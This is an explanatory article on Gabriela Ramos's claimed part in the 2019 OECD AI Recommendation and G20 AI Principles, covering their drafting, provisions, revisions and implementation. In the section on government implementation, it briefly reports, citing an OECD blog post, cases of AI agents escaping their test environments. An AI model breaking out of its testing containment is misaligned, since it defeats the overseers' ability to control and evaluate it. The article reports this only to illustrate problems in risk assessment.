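# Gabriela Ramos and the OECD and G20 AI Principles of 2019

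## Ramos's post at the OECD and what she is credited with

Gabriela Ramos is a Mexican economist and diplomat. In May 2019 the Council of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body where the governments of mostly wealthy democracies compare policies and write common standards, adopted a Recommendation on artificial intelligence. It was the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, and in June the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles taken from it. Throughout this period Ramos was the OECD's chief of staff and its sherpa, or chief representative, to the G20. She later ran UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI and, as the UK National Commission for UNESCO reported in *Candidates for next Director-General of UNESCO announced* (2025), stood for Director-General. Because of these roles, her name often comes up in connection with the 2019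 texts. Her personal contribution to them is harder to establish, because most accounts of it are in short biographies on the websites of conferences and institutes.

### The OECD, the G20 and soft law

The OECD dates from 1961 and had 38 member countries by June 2024, according to Kowalski and Mackenzie (2024) in *OECD Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. By the OECD's own count, its framework has produced more than 500 legal instruments, though it is not famous for making rules. Salzman remarked in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* that even among international lawyers, few know what it really does.

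Some of these are Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain when the Council adopted them. A Recommendation is not binding, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment that comes with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" its principles. An Adherent is a government that has formally accepted the Recommendation, and it need not be an OECD member. Of the 42 countries that adopted the AI text in May 2019, six were not OECD members, according to the OECD's slides *AISIS outcomes*. By May 2024 the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union.

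Texts like this are soft law, meaning agreed rules that carry political weight but that no court can enforce. A ministry can use their definitions or aims in national policy, but it doesn't have to. The OECD has no sanctions even for its binding instruments, according to Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil's environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023). It relies on peer pressure, which it applies by publishing countries' performance side by side. For AI, this pressure comes through reporting. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) requires the committee that proposed it to report to the Council on its implementation, first after five years and then regularly. In the first such report, in 2024, the OECD assessed its own text and concluded that adherents were implementing it, though parts needed updating.

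In an early 2017 interview with the magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT, Ramos took pride in the OECD's reputation for monitoring and peer review in the fight against corruption. She also said that once G20 leaders had agreed on something, one had to be "merciless" in pushing them to carry it out.

The G20 is a looser body than the OECD. In 2019 it consisted of 19 countries and the European Union, which made up about 85% of the world economy and two-thirds of the world's population, according to the OECD's *What is the G20?*. It started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders first met in November 2008, during the financial crisis. One country holds the presidency for a year, steers the agenda and hosts the summit, as the G20 explains on its site. The leaders' agreements at the summit are also soft law.

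Kirton's *The OECD's Contribution to G20 Summit Implementation, 2008–2023* (2025) examines whether G20 members are more likely to carry out commitments that mention the OECD. It uses 436 summit commitments whose implementation the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group had assessed. Members carried out the eleven that mentioned the OECD at an average rate of 76%, against 71% for all the commitments. The gap is small and rests on very few cases. Seven of the eleven concerned international tax, where the average was 75% whether or not a commitment mentioned the OECD, so some of the apparent advantage is probably due to members keeping tax commitments more often. None of the 18 assessed commitments on digitalisation mentioned the OECD, so the results provide no evidence about AI. Kirton calls for much more research before anyone draws confident conclusions.

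### Chief of staff to the Secretary-General

Earlier in her career, Ramos held posts in the Mexican government, including director of economic affairs and OECD issues at the foreign ministry, according to the RSA's speaker page *Gabriela Ramos*. Cliffipedia's *Gabriela Ramos*, a copy of her Wikipedia article from August 2025, gives the fullest chronology. According to this chronology, she left the ministry in 1998, spent two years as a founding partner of Portico, a public policy consultancy, and ran the OECD's Mexico office from 2000 to 2006. She then moved to Paris as deputy chief of staff, and in 2008 she became sherpa and chief of staff to the Secretary-General, Angel Gurría.

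The dates are not entirely consistent. The opening of the same article lists her as chief of staff and sherpa from 2000, which contradicts its own career section. The Boao Forum for Asia's *Gabriela Ramos* (2016) lists her as advising the Secretary-General in her post "since 2006", which probably counts her time as deputy as part of the later job. Ramos told Japan SPOTLIGHT that the OECD first got a G20 sherpa when President Obama invited it to the Pittsburgh summit, which was held in 2009. A 2008 appointment could still be right for the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. These discrepancies don't affect the AI texts, because an OECD (2019) press release of 30 June 2019 gives her both titles. She did not move to UNESCO until July 2020, if the month given in The Org's *Gabriela Ramos*, a career-profile page, is correct.

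The OECD's own biography of its chief of staff, *Ms. Gabriela Ramos*, from about 2020, lists her duties as supporting Secretary-General Gurría's leadership, overseeing the secretariat that handles relations with non-member countries, and supervising the work on employment and social affairs, including gender. A 2019 conference biography from Les Rencontres Économiques, *Gabriela Ramos*, adds education. Neither biography lists digital policy. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which is made up of government delegates, proposed the AI Recommendation to the Council.

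Ramos oversaw preparations for the yearly Ministerial Council Meeting, where ministers sit as the OECD's Council, according to speakers' biographies that the Provincia autonoma di Trento posted in 2016. Ministers adopted the AI Recommendation at the 2019 meeting. It seems likely that Ramos still had this duty then, though later biographies don't mention it. If so, her office helped organise the meeting, but that would not show that she helped write the Recommendation.

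Ramos was most closely associated with Inclusive Growth, a programme to address widening inequality of income and opportunity across OECD countries. She told Japan SPOTLIGHT that some 40% of people in these countries had been left behind. Because people on low incomes have worse chances of good schooling, health and jobs, she argued, economies were wasting talent and becoming less productive, so governments should tackle inequality and slow productivity growth together. Lamia Kamal-Chaoui coordinated the programme from 2013 under Ramos's direct supervision, prepared reports for the ministerial meetings and launched a coalition of mayors.

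The first of the five values in the AI Recommendation, "inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", fits the wording of Ramos's programme, but this is weak evidence that she influenced the text. The OECD ran Inclusive Growth as an effort across the whole organisation, so many people could have introduced the phrase without any prompting from her.

She also led New Approaches to Economic Challenges, a project to rethink economic analysis after the financial crisis using complexity science, psychology, history and other fields. In 2019 she launched Business for Inclusive Growth, a group of 40 multinational companies that pledged to reduce inequality. Gender equality was a theme in all of this work, and most of the awards she received from other organisations were in that area.

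### What a sherpa without a country can do

The word "sherpa" comes from the Himalayan people who guide climbers up mountains. G20 Germany's *Sherpas pave the way for G20 summit* (2016) calls the G20 sherpas the leaders' "authorised personal negotiators". They prepare for the summit over a series of meetings. A national sherpa can accept or refuse wording on behalf of a president or prime minister.

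As the OECD's sherpa, Ramos spoke for no government, had no vote and signed nothing on a country's behalf, because the OECD is not a G20 member. International organisations take part at the invitation of each presidency. The OECD lists its contributions in *What is the G20?*: it helps to define the agenda, supplies analysis and policy options, contributes its own standards, helps to forge consensus around the presidency's priorities, and checks whether members have kept their promises. In practice, such an organisation can arrive with a report and a written proposal, perhaps with wording that its own members have agreed to elsewhere, and then look for changes that the remaining countries can accept. This gives it real influence, especially when the presidency is short of time or staff, but only if a government wants the help.

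In two cases, the OECD had the expertise for G20 work, but a G20 member created the opening. Ramos said in the 2017 interview that the OECD had a mandate to monitor protectionist trade measures for the G20 before it took part in its meetings, because Yoichi Otabe, a former Japanese sherpa, had "pushed very hard" for it. The request for a global forum on excess steel capacity, with the OECD as facilitator, came out of China's G20 presidency in 2016.

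Ramos shared the sherpa's work with colleagues. The Global Governance and Sherpa Unit, which reported to her, was responsible for coordinating everything the OECD sent to the G20. According to his OECD speaker biography, Andreas Schaal headed the Sherpa Office from 2013 to 2016 and was deputy ("sous") sherpa until 2018, representing the organisation at sous-sherpa meetings. The Secretary-General spoke for the OECD at leaders' meetings, and its chief economist covered the meetings of finance deputies. Ramos was also responsible for the organisation's contributions to the G7 and to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. A statement that she "contributed" to a G20 outcome could therefore mean anything from negotiating a paragraph to being in charge of the office that submitted the paper.

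### The claims in her biographies

Ramos is most often credited with contributing, at the G20, to "the adoption of the principles of artificial intelligence". The claim appears in the World Economic Forum's profile *Gabriela Ramos*, from around 2022, in a list that also includes tax reform and gender equality. The same sentence is in the World Science Forum's *Ms Gabriela Ramos*, and WB Collaborative's *Gabriela Ramos* has it with a few words changed. The shared wording almost certainly came from Ramos or her staff at UNESCO, so the three profiles amount to one claim from an interested party, made about three years after the event. The text is also careless, since it calls the G20's target for narrowing the gap between men and women in the workforce a "gender quota".

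The COVID-19 Commission's *Gabriela Ramos* makes a stronger version of the claim. It says she "has been key in delivering major OECD contributions and international standards" to the global agenda, and lists "artificial intelligence and data" as one item among several. The page introduces her as a UNESCO official but describes her OECD duties in the present tense, as if she still had them. Most likely, someone took a biography from her last months at the OECD and changed the opening. That would make this the earliest of these claims, written within about a year of the events. But it is still promotional writing, probably from her own office. It also credits her only with delivering standards to bodies like the G20, which was her job as sherpa, and doesn't claim that she wrote them.

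According to the Wikipedia text that Cliffipedia copied, Ramos supported members' efforts to adopt the AI principles at the June 2019 Osaka summit. This claim does have a footnote, but it cites the Japan SPOTLIGHT interview, which was published more than two years before the summit and in which she discusses the digital economy but not AI. The claim may well be true, but the interview doesn't support it.

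Other biographies leave the AI principles out. The OECD's own is the most interesting of these because her employer published it around the time of the principles. It lists her promotion of the G20 gender target, the steel forum, the G20's climate and growth analysis and Business for Inclusive Growth, "among many other deliverables". That last phrase may include AI, but AI is not one of the four items named. When she spoke at the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* in 2021, the organisers began their account of her OECD years with New Approaches to Economic Challenges, Inclusive Growth and the gender strategy, a slightly odd choice for that audience if she had been central to the AI principles.

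The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's biography, *Gabriela Ramos*, mentions an honorary doctorate of July 2026, so it dates from then or later. It presents her first as someone who shapes worldwide agreements on AI, but credits her with AI work only at UNESCO. For her time at the OECD, it lists negotiations on the financial crisis, COVID-19, tax transparency and climate. The Oxford Internet Institute has used the same wording, so she or her staff probably supplied this biography too. It leaves out the 2019 principles even though the institute studies AI governance, but that doesn't amount to a retraction. UNESCO's AI text covers 194 countries and she directly ran the department behind it, so anyone with room for one AI achievement would pick that one. The omission also fits with RIS's *Interview with Gabriela Ramos*, in which Ramos, then a candidate at UNESCO, summed up her two decades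 at the OECD as "hard core economic issues, investment, trade, macroeconomics".

The modest version of the claim is very likely correct, because the OECD counts the G20 AI Principles among its contributions to the G20, and Ramos was the official responsible for those contributions. No witness or document has been found to support the stronger claim that she personally shaped the principles or won governments over to them. The OECD's published background to the Recommendation credits the committee and a group of more than 50 experts, and names no member of staff. In the press release from the end of the Osaka summit, Gurría talks about AI, while Ramos talks about the gender pay gap.

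No colleague, national delegate or fellow sherpa seems to have publicly described her work on AI in 2019. Such accounts may exist, and behind-the-scenes work tends to leave little record. The nearest thing to outside recognition is the AI policy leader award she received from the Center for AI and Digital Policy in 2024, but in her post about it she thanked the center for honouring UNESCO's work.

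## Drafting and adopting the OECD Recommendation, 2016 to May 2019

### From a G7 meeting to an expert group

The OECD's work on AI principles started with a push from Japan, which put AI on the agenda of a ministers' meeting during its 2016 G7 presidency. Makiko Yamada, who ran that discussion and later became a vice-minister at Japan's communications ministry, described it at a Berlin session transcribed in the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Japan gave the ministers a draft list of eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Yamada said Japan wanted an instrument that many countries could share, because AI's effects multiply when systems connect over networks.

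The list was only reference material, but Japan then encouraged the OECD to study AI and hold events on it, according to Karine Perset, an OECD official for AI policy who spoke at the same session. The OECD held a foresight forum on AI in 2016. In October 2017 it held a conference in Paris, "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", with support from Yamada's ministry. More than 300 experts and policymakers attended. Perset said these events led to fairly broad agreement that governments needed high-level principles.

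In May 2018 the Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to form an expert group, AIGO, to work out what the principles should cover. The OECD's list of the group's members has 55 names. Of these, 31 came from the delegations of 23 countries and two from the European Commission. Among the countries outside the OECD, Russia sent two people, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent one each. Business had four seats, trade unions two, civil society two and the technical community one. The other 13 members were invited experts, including Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind and Moez Chakchouk, an assistant director-general of UNESCO. Wonki Min, a vice-minister at Korea's science ministry, chaired both the group and the committee that would receive its work.

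AIGO met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February. One subgroup worked on what counts as AI and another on the stages in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. The OECD published the results of both in *Scoping the OECD AI principles*. Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, a member of AIGO, told the Berlin session that she found the work unique for its attention to everyone with an active role in a system, including those who deploy, operate and maintain it. The Recommendation calls these people and organisations "AI actors".

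### From the experts' proposal to the ministers

The committee turned AIGO's output into a draft Recommendation and consulted other OECD bodies. It approved the final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019, about a month after the experts had met in Dubai. The Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. An OECD (2019) press release from that day lists the first adherents as the OECD's 36 members at the time, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

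The OECD staff who serve the committee's delegates probably did much of the drafting. Audrey Plonk, who headed the digital economy policy division by November 2019, told the Berlin session that "our division developed the AI principles". Perset worked in that division and presented the history of the text. The OECD's published notes from a meeting of the expert network that succeeded AIGO name her and Nobu Nishigata as the Secretariat's representatives. Nishigata's part in the 2019 draft is less clear.

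Digital policy is not among the duties listed in Ramos's OECD biographies, so any influence she had on the Recommendation probably came through the Secretary-General's office, which had several chances to shape it. The office coordinated the OECD's work for the G7, where the subject first came up, although Yamada and Perset did not mention the sherpa's office in their account of this. Ramos also supervised the work on employment and social affairs, so her staff could have commented on the passages about jobs during the consultation of other OECD bodies.

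The office could also give the text political support. In a speech at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 25 February 2019, Secretary-General Angel Gurría announced that the experts had reached agreement in Dubai "just a few days ago", called this "an immense achievement" and hoped for intergovernmental guidelines by the middle of the year (Gurría, 2019). A chief of staff usually has a say in what her superior promises and when. The ministerial meeting in May, which Ramos's office probably helped to prepare, had the digital transition as its theme, so the AI text fit the agenda. Choosing that theme or holding everyone to the May date would have helped the Recommendation without affecting its wording. The office had less influence at AIGO's meetings and the committee's vote in March, where outside experts and national delegates made the decisions.

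The press release of 22 May quotes Gurría but doesn't mention Ramos. His Barcelona speech, the AIGO list and the OECD background note to the Recommendation don't mention her either. This is weak evidence against her having had a role, because the list and the note don't name Perset or any other OECD official. The Berlin session is slightly stronger evidence. Plonk, Perset and Yamada recounted the history there only six months after the adoption, and Plonk singled out a Japanese official, Yoichi Iida, for his work at the G20, but none of them mentioned Ramos. However, Plonk and Perset were describing their own division's work, and people who do that often leave out senior leadership.

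### The ten provisions

The Recommendation opens with definitions. The 2019 version defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Its degree of autonomy can vary. The definition covers both software that scores loan applications and the controls of a self-driving car.

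The first five provisions are values, mostly addressed to AI actors:

- 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Everyone who works with AI or feels its effects should steer it towards good outcomes for people and the planet. Examples are extending human abilities, including underrepresented groups, reducing economic, social and gender inequalities, and protecting nature.
- 1.2, human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality and labour rights. They should build in safeguards, such as the possibility for a human to make the decision.
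- 1.3, transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work, and be able to understand its results. Someone whom a result harms should get a plain account of the factors and logic behind it, so that they can challenge it.
- 1.4, robustness, security and safety. Systems should work properly and pose no "unreasonable safety risk", even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of data, processes and decisions so that others can investigate an outcome, and they should manage risks at every stage of a system's life.
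- 1.5, accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four values. In 2019 this provision was a single sentence.

The other five are recommendations to governments:

- 2.1, research and development. Governments should consider long-term public funding, including for research on the social, legal and ethical questions, and should encourage private investment. They should also consider paying for open datasets that are representative and protect privacy.
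- 2.2, a digital ecosystem. Researchers and companies need computing infrastructure and ways to share data and know-how. The Recommendation's example is the data trust, an arrangement for managing and sharing data collectively.
- 2.3, the policy environment. Governments should make it easier to move AI from the laboratory into use, for instance by letting companies test systems under controlled conditions, and should review their existing rules.
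- 2.4, skills and jobs. Governments should train people throughout their working lives, support those who lose their jobs to AI and involve employers and unions in managing the change.
- 2.5, international co-operation. Governments should share knowledge, promote common technical standards and develop comparable measures of AI research and use.

Both the heading and the text of Principle 1.1 resemble Ramos's Inclusive Growth programme, including the mention of gender. Japan's 2016 list had nothing like it, so someone added the idea between then and February 2019, when Gurría said the experts' proposals aimed at "sustainable and inclusive growth". But by then the OECD used such phrases routinely. The Recommendation's preamble cites the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and an earlier OECD declaration on small businesses with "Productivity and Inclusive Growth" in its title. The OECD also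 had a framework for measuring well-being, which Gurría mentioned in the same speech.

Provision 2.4 fits Ramos's responsibility for employment policy, but the trade unions had two seats in AIGO and also had strong reasons to ask for it. The fit suggests that Ramos would have liked the text, but establishing that she shaped it would require drafts or correspondence recording who proposed which words.

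### Changes to the text and its use in law

The definition was the first part to need revision, because a chatbot that writes an essay doesn't obviously make a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and its objectives may be unstated. The Council revised it on 8 November 2023. According to the OECD's implementation report (2024), objectives can now be explicit or implicit, input can come from people or machines, and "content" counts as an output. The new wording also allows for systems that keep changing after release, and it replaces "real" environments with "physical" ones.

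The same report, which the OECD prepared for the ministerial meeting of May 2024, proposed changes to the principles. Most of them responded to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The OECD wanted to add references to disinformation, deliberate misuse and intellectual property, and to put privacy in the heading of principle 1.2. After governments discussed the loss of human control over AI at a summit in Britain in November 2023, it also proposed that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Keeping records and managing risks would move from principle 1.4 to 1.5, giving the accountability principle some content of its own.

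Adherents updated the principles that month, according to the OECD. Some of the changes appear in the current headings, which the OECD lists in a description of its newer AI index. Heading 2.2 now refers to an "inclusive" ecosystem and 2.3 to "interoperable" governance, meaning that different countries' rules should be compatible.

The revised definition has had the most direct legal effect. The OECD reported that the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both adopted it. The AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires checks on "high-risk" systems before they go on the market, so its definition of AI helps determine which products have to comply. The convention binds the countries that join it. The definition's use in these laws is probably the best evidence that the Recommendation has had practical effects, even though it is not binding itself. But both laws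 use the wording of November 2023, which was adopted more than three years after Ramos left the OECD.

The number of adherents grew slowly, reaching 46 countries by December 2023. These were 38 OECD members, which by then included Colombia and Costa Rica, and eight non-members. Egypt, Malta, Singapore and Ukraine had become adherents since 2019. Including the European Union, there were 47 adherents in May 2024.

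To help governments apply the text, the OECD launched the AI Policy Observatory, or OECD.AI, in February 2020, a year after Gurría announced it in Barcelona. The website has a database of national policies, a monitor of harmful incidents involving AI and a catalogue of more than 700 tools for making AI trustworthy, by the OECD's count in 2024. In July 2024 the OECD also merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a research and policy initiative that Canada and France had founded. The combined partnership had 44 members, according to the OECD, including India, Senegal and Serbia, none of which had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023. The partnership nevertheless treats the text as its foundation. When the OECD (2026) announced a meeting of the partnership's ministers in New Delhi for February 2026, it described their aims as "grounded in the OECD Recommendation on AI".

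### Whether governments carry it out

The main criticism of the principles is that they are vague and unenforceable. No OECD Recommendation is enforceable, and the vagueness is clear from the text. Four of the five values in the 2019 version apply only as far as is "consistent with the state of art", and three of the five recommendations to governments use the phrase "should consider". The text does not specify how much explanation is enough or when a safety risk becomes unreasonable, so a company could make a modest effort and sincerely believe that it complies.

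In its May 2019 press release, the OECD defended the AI principles by saying that its non-binding texts had shaped laws before. It cited the OECD Privacy Guidelines, which it said underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. The precedent is reasonable, but it can't show whether the AI principles are working.

In 2021 and 2023 the OECD reviewed how governments were applying the Recommendation, and in 2024 it reported to the Council. The report draws mainly on the Observatory's database. Twice a year, the OECD asks national contact points to report new policies for the database. In January 2024 it had 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from adherents and the European Union. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 adherents had one by the time of the report. The OECD linked more than 300 initiatives to inclusive growth and well-being,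 about 290 to research, 400 to the digital ecosystem and over 200 to skills and jobs. It concluded that there was progress on all ten provisions.

These figures show that governments have been active on AI, but not that the Recommendation is the reason. Governments report their own initiatives, and a count gives a small workshop the same weight as a major law. Some of the examples can't be effects of the Recommendation. Under transparency, the OECD cites a French law on algorithms in government from 2016, three years before the principle was adopted. Countries would also have written AI strategies after 2017 without the OECD, because the technology was attracting so much money and attention. Better evidence of influence comes from governments that say they used the principles. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on them for their national strategies, and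 Britain and Israel based their own non-binding principles on them.

The OECD also sent a questionnaire to national delegates in December 2023. Most of the adherents that replied said the principles had helped them, mainly as a common reference and a starting point for policy. Some said the principles were so general that they were hard to turn into practical measures, a complaint critics had also made. Several added that the principles might not be enough without regulation. Few governments seem to have answered every part. The chart of the opportunities they saw in advanced AI has 17 respondents, while the chart of the risks has seven. The OECD's statement that "most Adherents" saw cyberattacks and disinformation as the main risks therefore seems to refer to most of those seven.

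A newer measure, the OECD.AI Index, relies less on counting policies. The OECD intended it to inform the 2024 review, but the technical paper came out only in February 2026. In that paper, the OECD (2026) combines 28 indicators into five components, one for each recommendation to governments. Its staff put the data on a common scale, estimated missing values, weighted the indicators and added them up. *ОЕСР* (2026), a short summary of the paper by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, reports large differences between countries and components in the results for 2023 and 2024.

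The Index improves comparisons between countries but addresses only part of the criticism. It leaves out the five values, which governments found hardest to apply. So far it covers only OECD members, although the OECD plans to extend it to the rest of the Global Partnership. It also measures national capabilities in AI, so a rich country with strong universities and plenty of computing power could score well even if its government had not used the Recommendation.

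Other studies suggest that governments find some parts of the Recommendation easier than others. Under 2.4, they are supposed to train workers and see that the change AI brings is fair to them. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers roughly 135 countries, found retraining frameworks in 53% of them but labour protection frameworks in only 29%, as reported in the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Many of these countries never adhered to the Recommendation, so the figures reflect governments in general more than adherents. Among the OECD's own members, almost all use AI somewhere in government, but only 28% systematically assess its effects, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*.

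Risk management has a further difficulty, which more detailed wording might not solve. In the OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on the Observatory's blog, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé discuss recent cases of AI agents escaping from their test environments. They argue that the usual methods of risk assessment require estimates of how likely and how bad a harm would be, which nobody can make with confidence for many new AI risks. They suggest that governments should also work on limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A company or ministry trying in good faith to follow the principle on risk would have the same trouble making these estimates.

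## How the G20 took over the principles at Tsukuba and Osaka, June 2019

### From the task force to the leaders' declaration

Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019 and wanted the group to agree on AI principles. It had little time to use the OECD's text, because its two-day meeting of G20 trade and digital economy ministers opened on 8 June in Tsukuba, a city north-east of Tokyo, 17 days after the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation.

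*G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, describes the two tracks in which the G20 works. Finance ministers and central bank governors lead one. The sherpas lead the other and oversee its working groups, where officials from the relevant ministries negotiate on their own subjects. The Digital Economy Task Force was one of these groups, so it formally came under the sherpas, but it had its own chair and reported to its own ministers.

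Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry chaired the task force. According to his GPAI profile, *Yoichi Iida*, he had also chaired the G7 working group that proposed an international discussion of AI principles in 2016, and had worked at the OECD in the early 1990s. The profile credits the task force with endorsing the G20 AI Principles and preparing language for the ministers' statement and the leaders' declaration.

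The Japan Times (2019) reported on 8 June that AI was on the agenda of G20 talks for the first time and that attention was on whether G20 ministers could agree on the OECD's principles. They agreed that same day, according to a news report that CAIDP reproduces, so officials had probably settled the text beforehand. The ministers' discussion was fairly general, judging by Iida's slides for a briefing in Japan that July. Many countries talked about AI's benefits and several described how they were using it, while developing countries worried about jobs and inequality.

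In their statement of 9 June, the G20 ministers (2019) committed to "a human-centered approach to AI, guided by the G20 AI Principles", which they attached as a non-binding annex. Japan's communications ministry listed this first among the meeting's digital results in *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019).

The leaders met in Osaka on 28 and 29 June. In paragraph 12 of their declaration, the G20 leaders (2019) reused most of the ministers' sentence but dropped the words "guided by". They committed to a human-centred approach and, separately, "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". The G20 Research Group, which lists summit commitments to check whether members keep them, counts the human-centred approach as a commitment and puts the welcome in square brackets. Others have used stronger words. The OECD called the leaders' welcome an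 "endorsement", and Ramos's biographies refer to the principles' "adoption".

The task force and the digital ministers therefore settled the AI text. The sherpas put a reference to it in the leaders' declaration, and even there they seem to have used mostly the task force's wording.

### The two texts compared

At the Berlin session in November 2019, Karine Perset of the OECD said that the G20 had committed to "similar" principles. According to the Internet Governance Forum transcript, Iida, who was chairing, corrected her: "actually, they are identical". He was right about the ten provisions, which are the same word for word apart from spellings such as "labor" for "labour". The text surrounding the provisions differs between the OECD's 2019 document and the G20's annex (G20, 2019).

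| Part of the OECD Recommendation | G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|
| Preamble | One line and a footnote naming the OECD as the source |
| Definitions of "AI system", "AI actors" and other terms | None, though the terms remain in use |
| Request that adherents promote and implement the five values | The G20 "supports" them |
| 1.1, inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Same wording |
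| 1.2, human-centred values and fairness | Same wording, American spelling |
| 1.3, transparency and explainability | Same wording |
| 1.4, robustness, security and safety | Same wording |
| 1.5, accountability | Same wording |
| Request that adherents carry out the five recommendations | The G20 "takes note of" them |
| 2.1, research and development | Same wording |
| 2.2, a digital ecosystem | Same wording |
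| 2.3, the policy environment | Same wording |
| 2.4, skills and jobs | Same wording, American spelling |
| 2.5, international co-operation | Same wording, American spelling |
| Instruction to monitor and report | None |

The most important change was that G20 governments supported the values, which mostly concern the people and companies that build and run AI, but only took note of the half of the text about what governments should do. In diplomatic language, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without agreeing to it. The ministers explained that the annex "offers guidance for consideration by policy makers". No participant has publicly explained why the two halves were treated differently. Some governments may have been reluctant to accept policy advice from an organisation they did not belong to, particularly as provision 2.5 calls for governments to work together "in the OECD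 and other global and regional fora".

The missing instruction to report matters too. It was the reason for the OECD's 2024 review, and the G20 gave nobody that job.

The G20 version still includes provision 1.2, under which AI actors should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted that phrase as part of the section the G20 supports.

### The six countries outside the OECD text

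The G20 mainly added countries that had not yet adhered to the principles. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists the first adherents to the OECD text, which included 13 of the G20's 19 countries. The other six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The European Union, also a G20 member, had not yet adhered in its own name, though most of its member states had.

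The G20 text let the six support the same values as the OECD Recommendation without dealing with the OECD. None of them had gone on to adhere to the Recommendation by December 2023.

Little is known about how Japan got them to agree. Iida told the Berlin session that the United States had given him "very strong support" in the G20 work. He also said it had been "very impressive for me, personally, to reach an agreement" with the Chinese government. He didn't say what China had asked for or whether it had objected to anything. No Chinese, Indian or Russian negotiator seems to have published an account.

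The G20 found it harder to agree on other subjects that month. At Tsukuba, the chairs issued a separate statement on trade, giving their own assessment of views that ministers "broadly shared". Ibaraki Prefecture's *G20 茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合* (2020) reproduces the statement. In Osaka, the leaders failed to renew the mandate of the global forum on excess steel capacity, as the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) noted in its assessment of the summit.

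### Ramos at Osaka

The OECD (2019) press release reports that Ramos spoke at a summit event about the G20's goal of narrowing the gap between the shares of men and women in paid work. This was probably the side event on women's empowerment listed in Iida's slides. She said some countries were not making enough progress. Women in G20 countries still earned 17% less than men on average and did more than their share of unpaid and part-time work. She named Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Korea as the countries that had reduced the gap in labour force participation the most, and she called for an end to discriminatory rules and to stereotypes in education and the media.

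Gurría spoke for the OECD on AI, telling the leaders during their talks on the digital economy that they were affirming an AI that is "centred on people". The OECD's magazine, the OECD Observer (2019), repeated his remarks in a short item on the principles that did not mention Ramos. He spoke for the organisation on AI again when the G20's digital ministers met in July 2020, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *OECD's Gurria Underscores AI Fairness at G-20 Meeting*.

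This is only weak evidence against Ramos's involvement, because addressing leaders was his job. Her post makes some involvement likely. Her unit coordinated what the OECD sent to the G20, so she should have known what it was giving Iida's task force. She or her deputy would normally have attended the sherpas' meetings on the draft declaration and seen the sentence on AI. That sentence names the OECD as the source of the principles, which was valuable publicity for the organisation. If a government had tried to remove the name, Ramos would have been the obvious person to object.

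There is no record that any government tried, or that Ramos attended the task force, changed a word of the annex or talked to Beijing or New Delhi about it. There was also little for her to draft, since the G20 took the ten provisions unchanged from the OECD and the leaders took their sentence almost whole from the ministers. If she made a difference at the G20, it was probably by persuading governments to accept a finished text, which would not show in the wording. Notes from the sherpas' meetings, or the recollections of Iida or Japan's sherpa, could settle whether she did.

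### Whether the agreement was cheap

A sceptic would say that the G20 agreed so quickly because governments had nothing to lose by agreeing. The text is non-binding, the leaders only welcomed it, and no one checks whether members follow it. Governments could not agree on steel and trade, where they had more to lose. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) found the declaration "more promising" on digital matters and considered the principles worth tracking, though it noted that the leaders had not gone into specifics.

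Defenders of the principles usually say they gave rival powers common terms for discussing AI. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, quotes a diplomat who called the G20 a "ginger group", meant to energise decisions that other bodies then take. On this view, getting China and the United States to support the same text was useful even if neither was obliged to act on it.

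The Berlin session, five months after Osaka, was an early test of this. Robert Strayer, a US State Department official, praised Japan's work at the G20. He then said that AI could follow two paths, one based on democracies' shared values and one authoritarian, and accused China of using facial recognition to pick out people for prison camps. A Chinese speaker later said that her government's own AI principles had "similar" concepts, such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric", and stressed economic development and reducing poverty. Both governments were willing to use the vocabulary, but it had not brought them closer to agreeing on what AI should be allowed to do.

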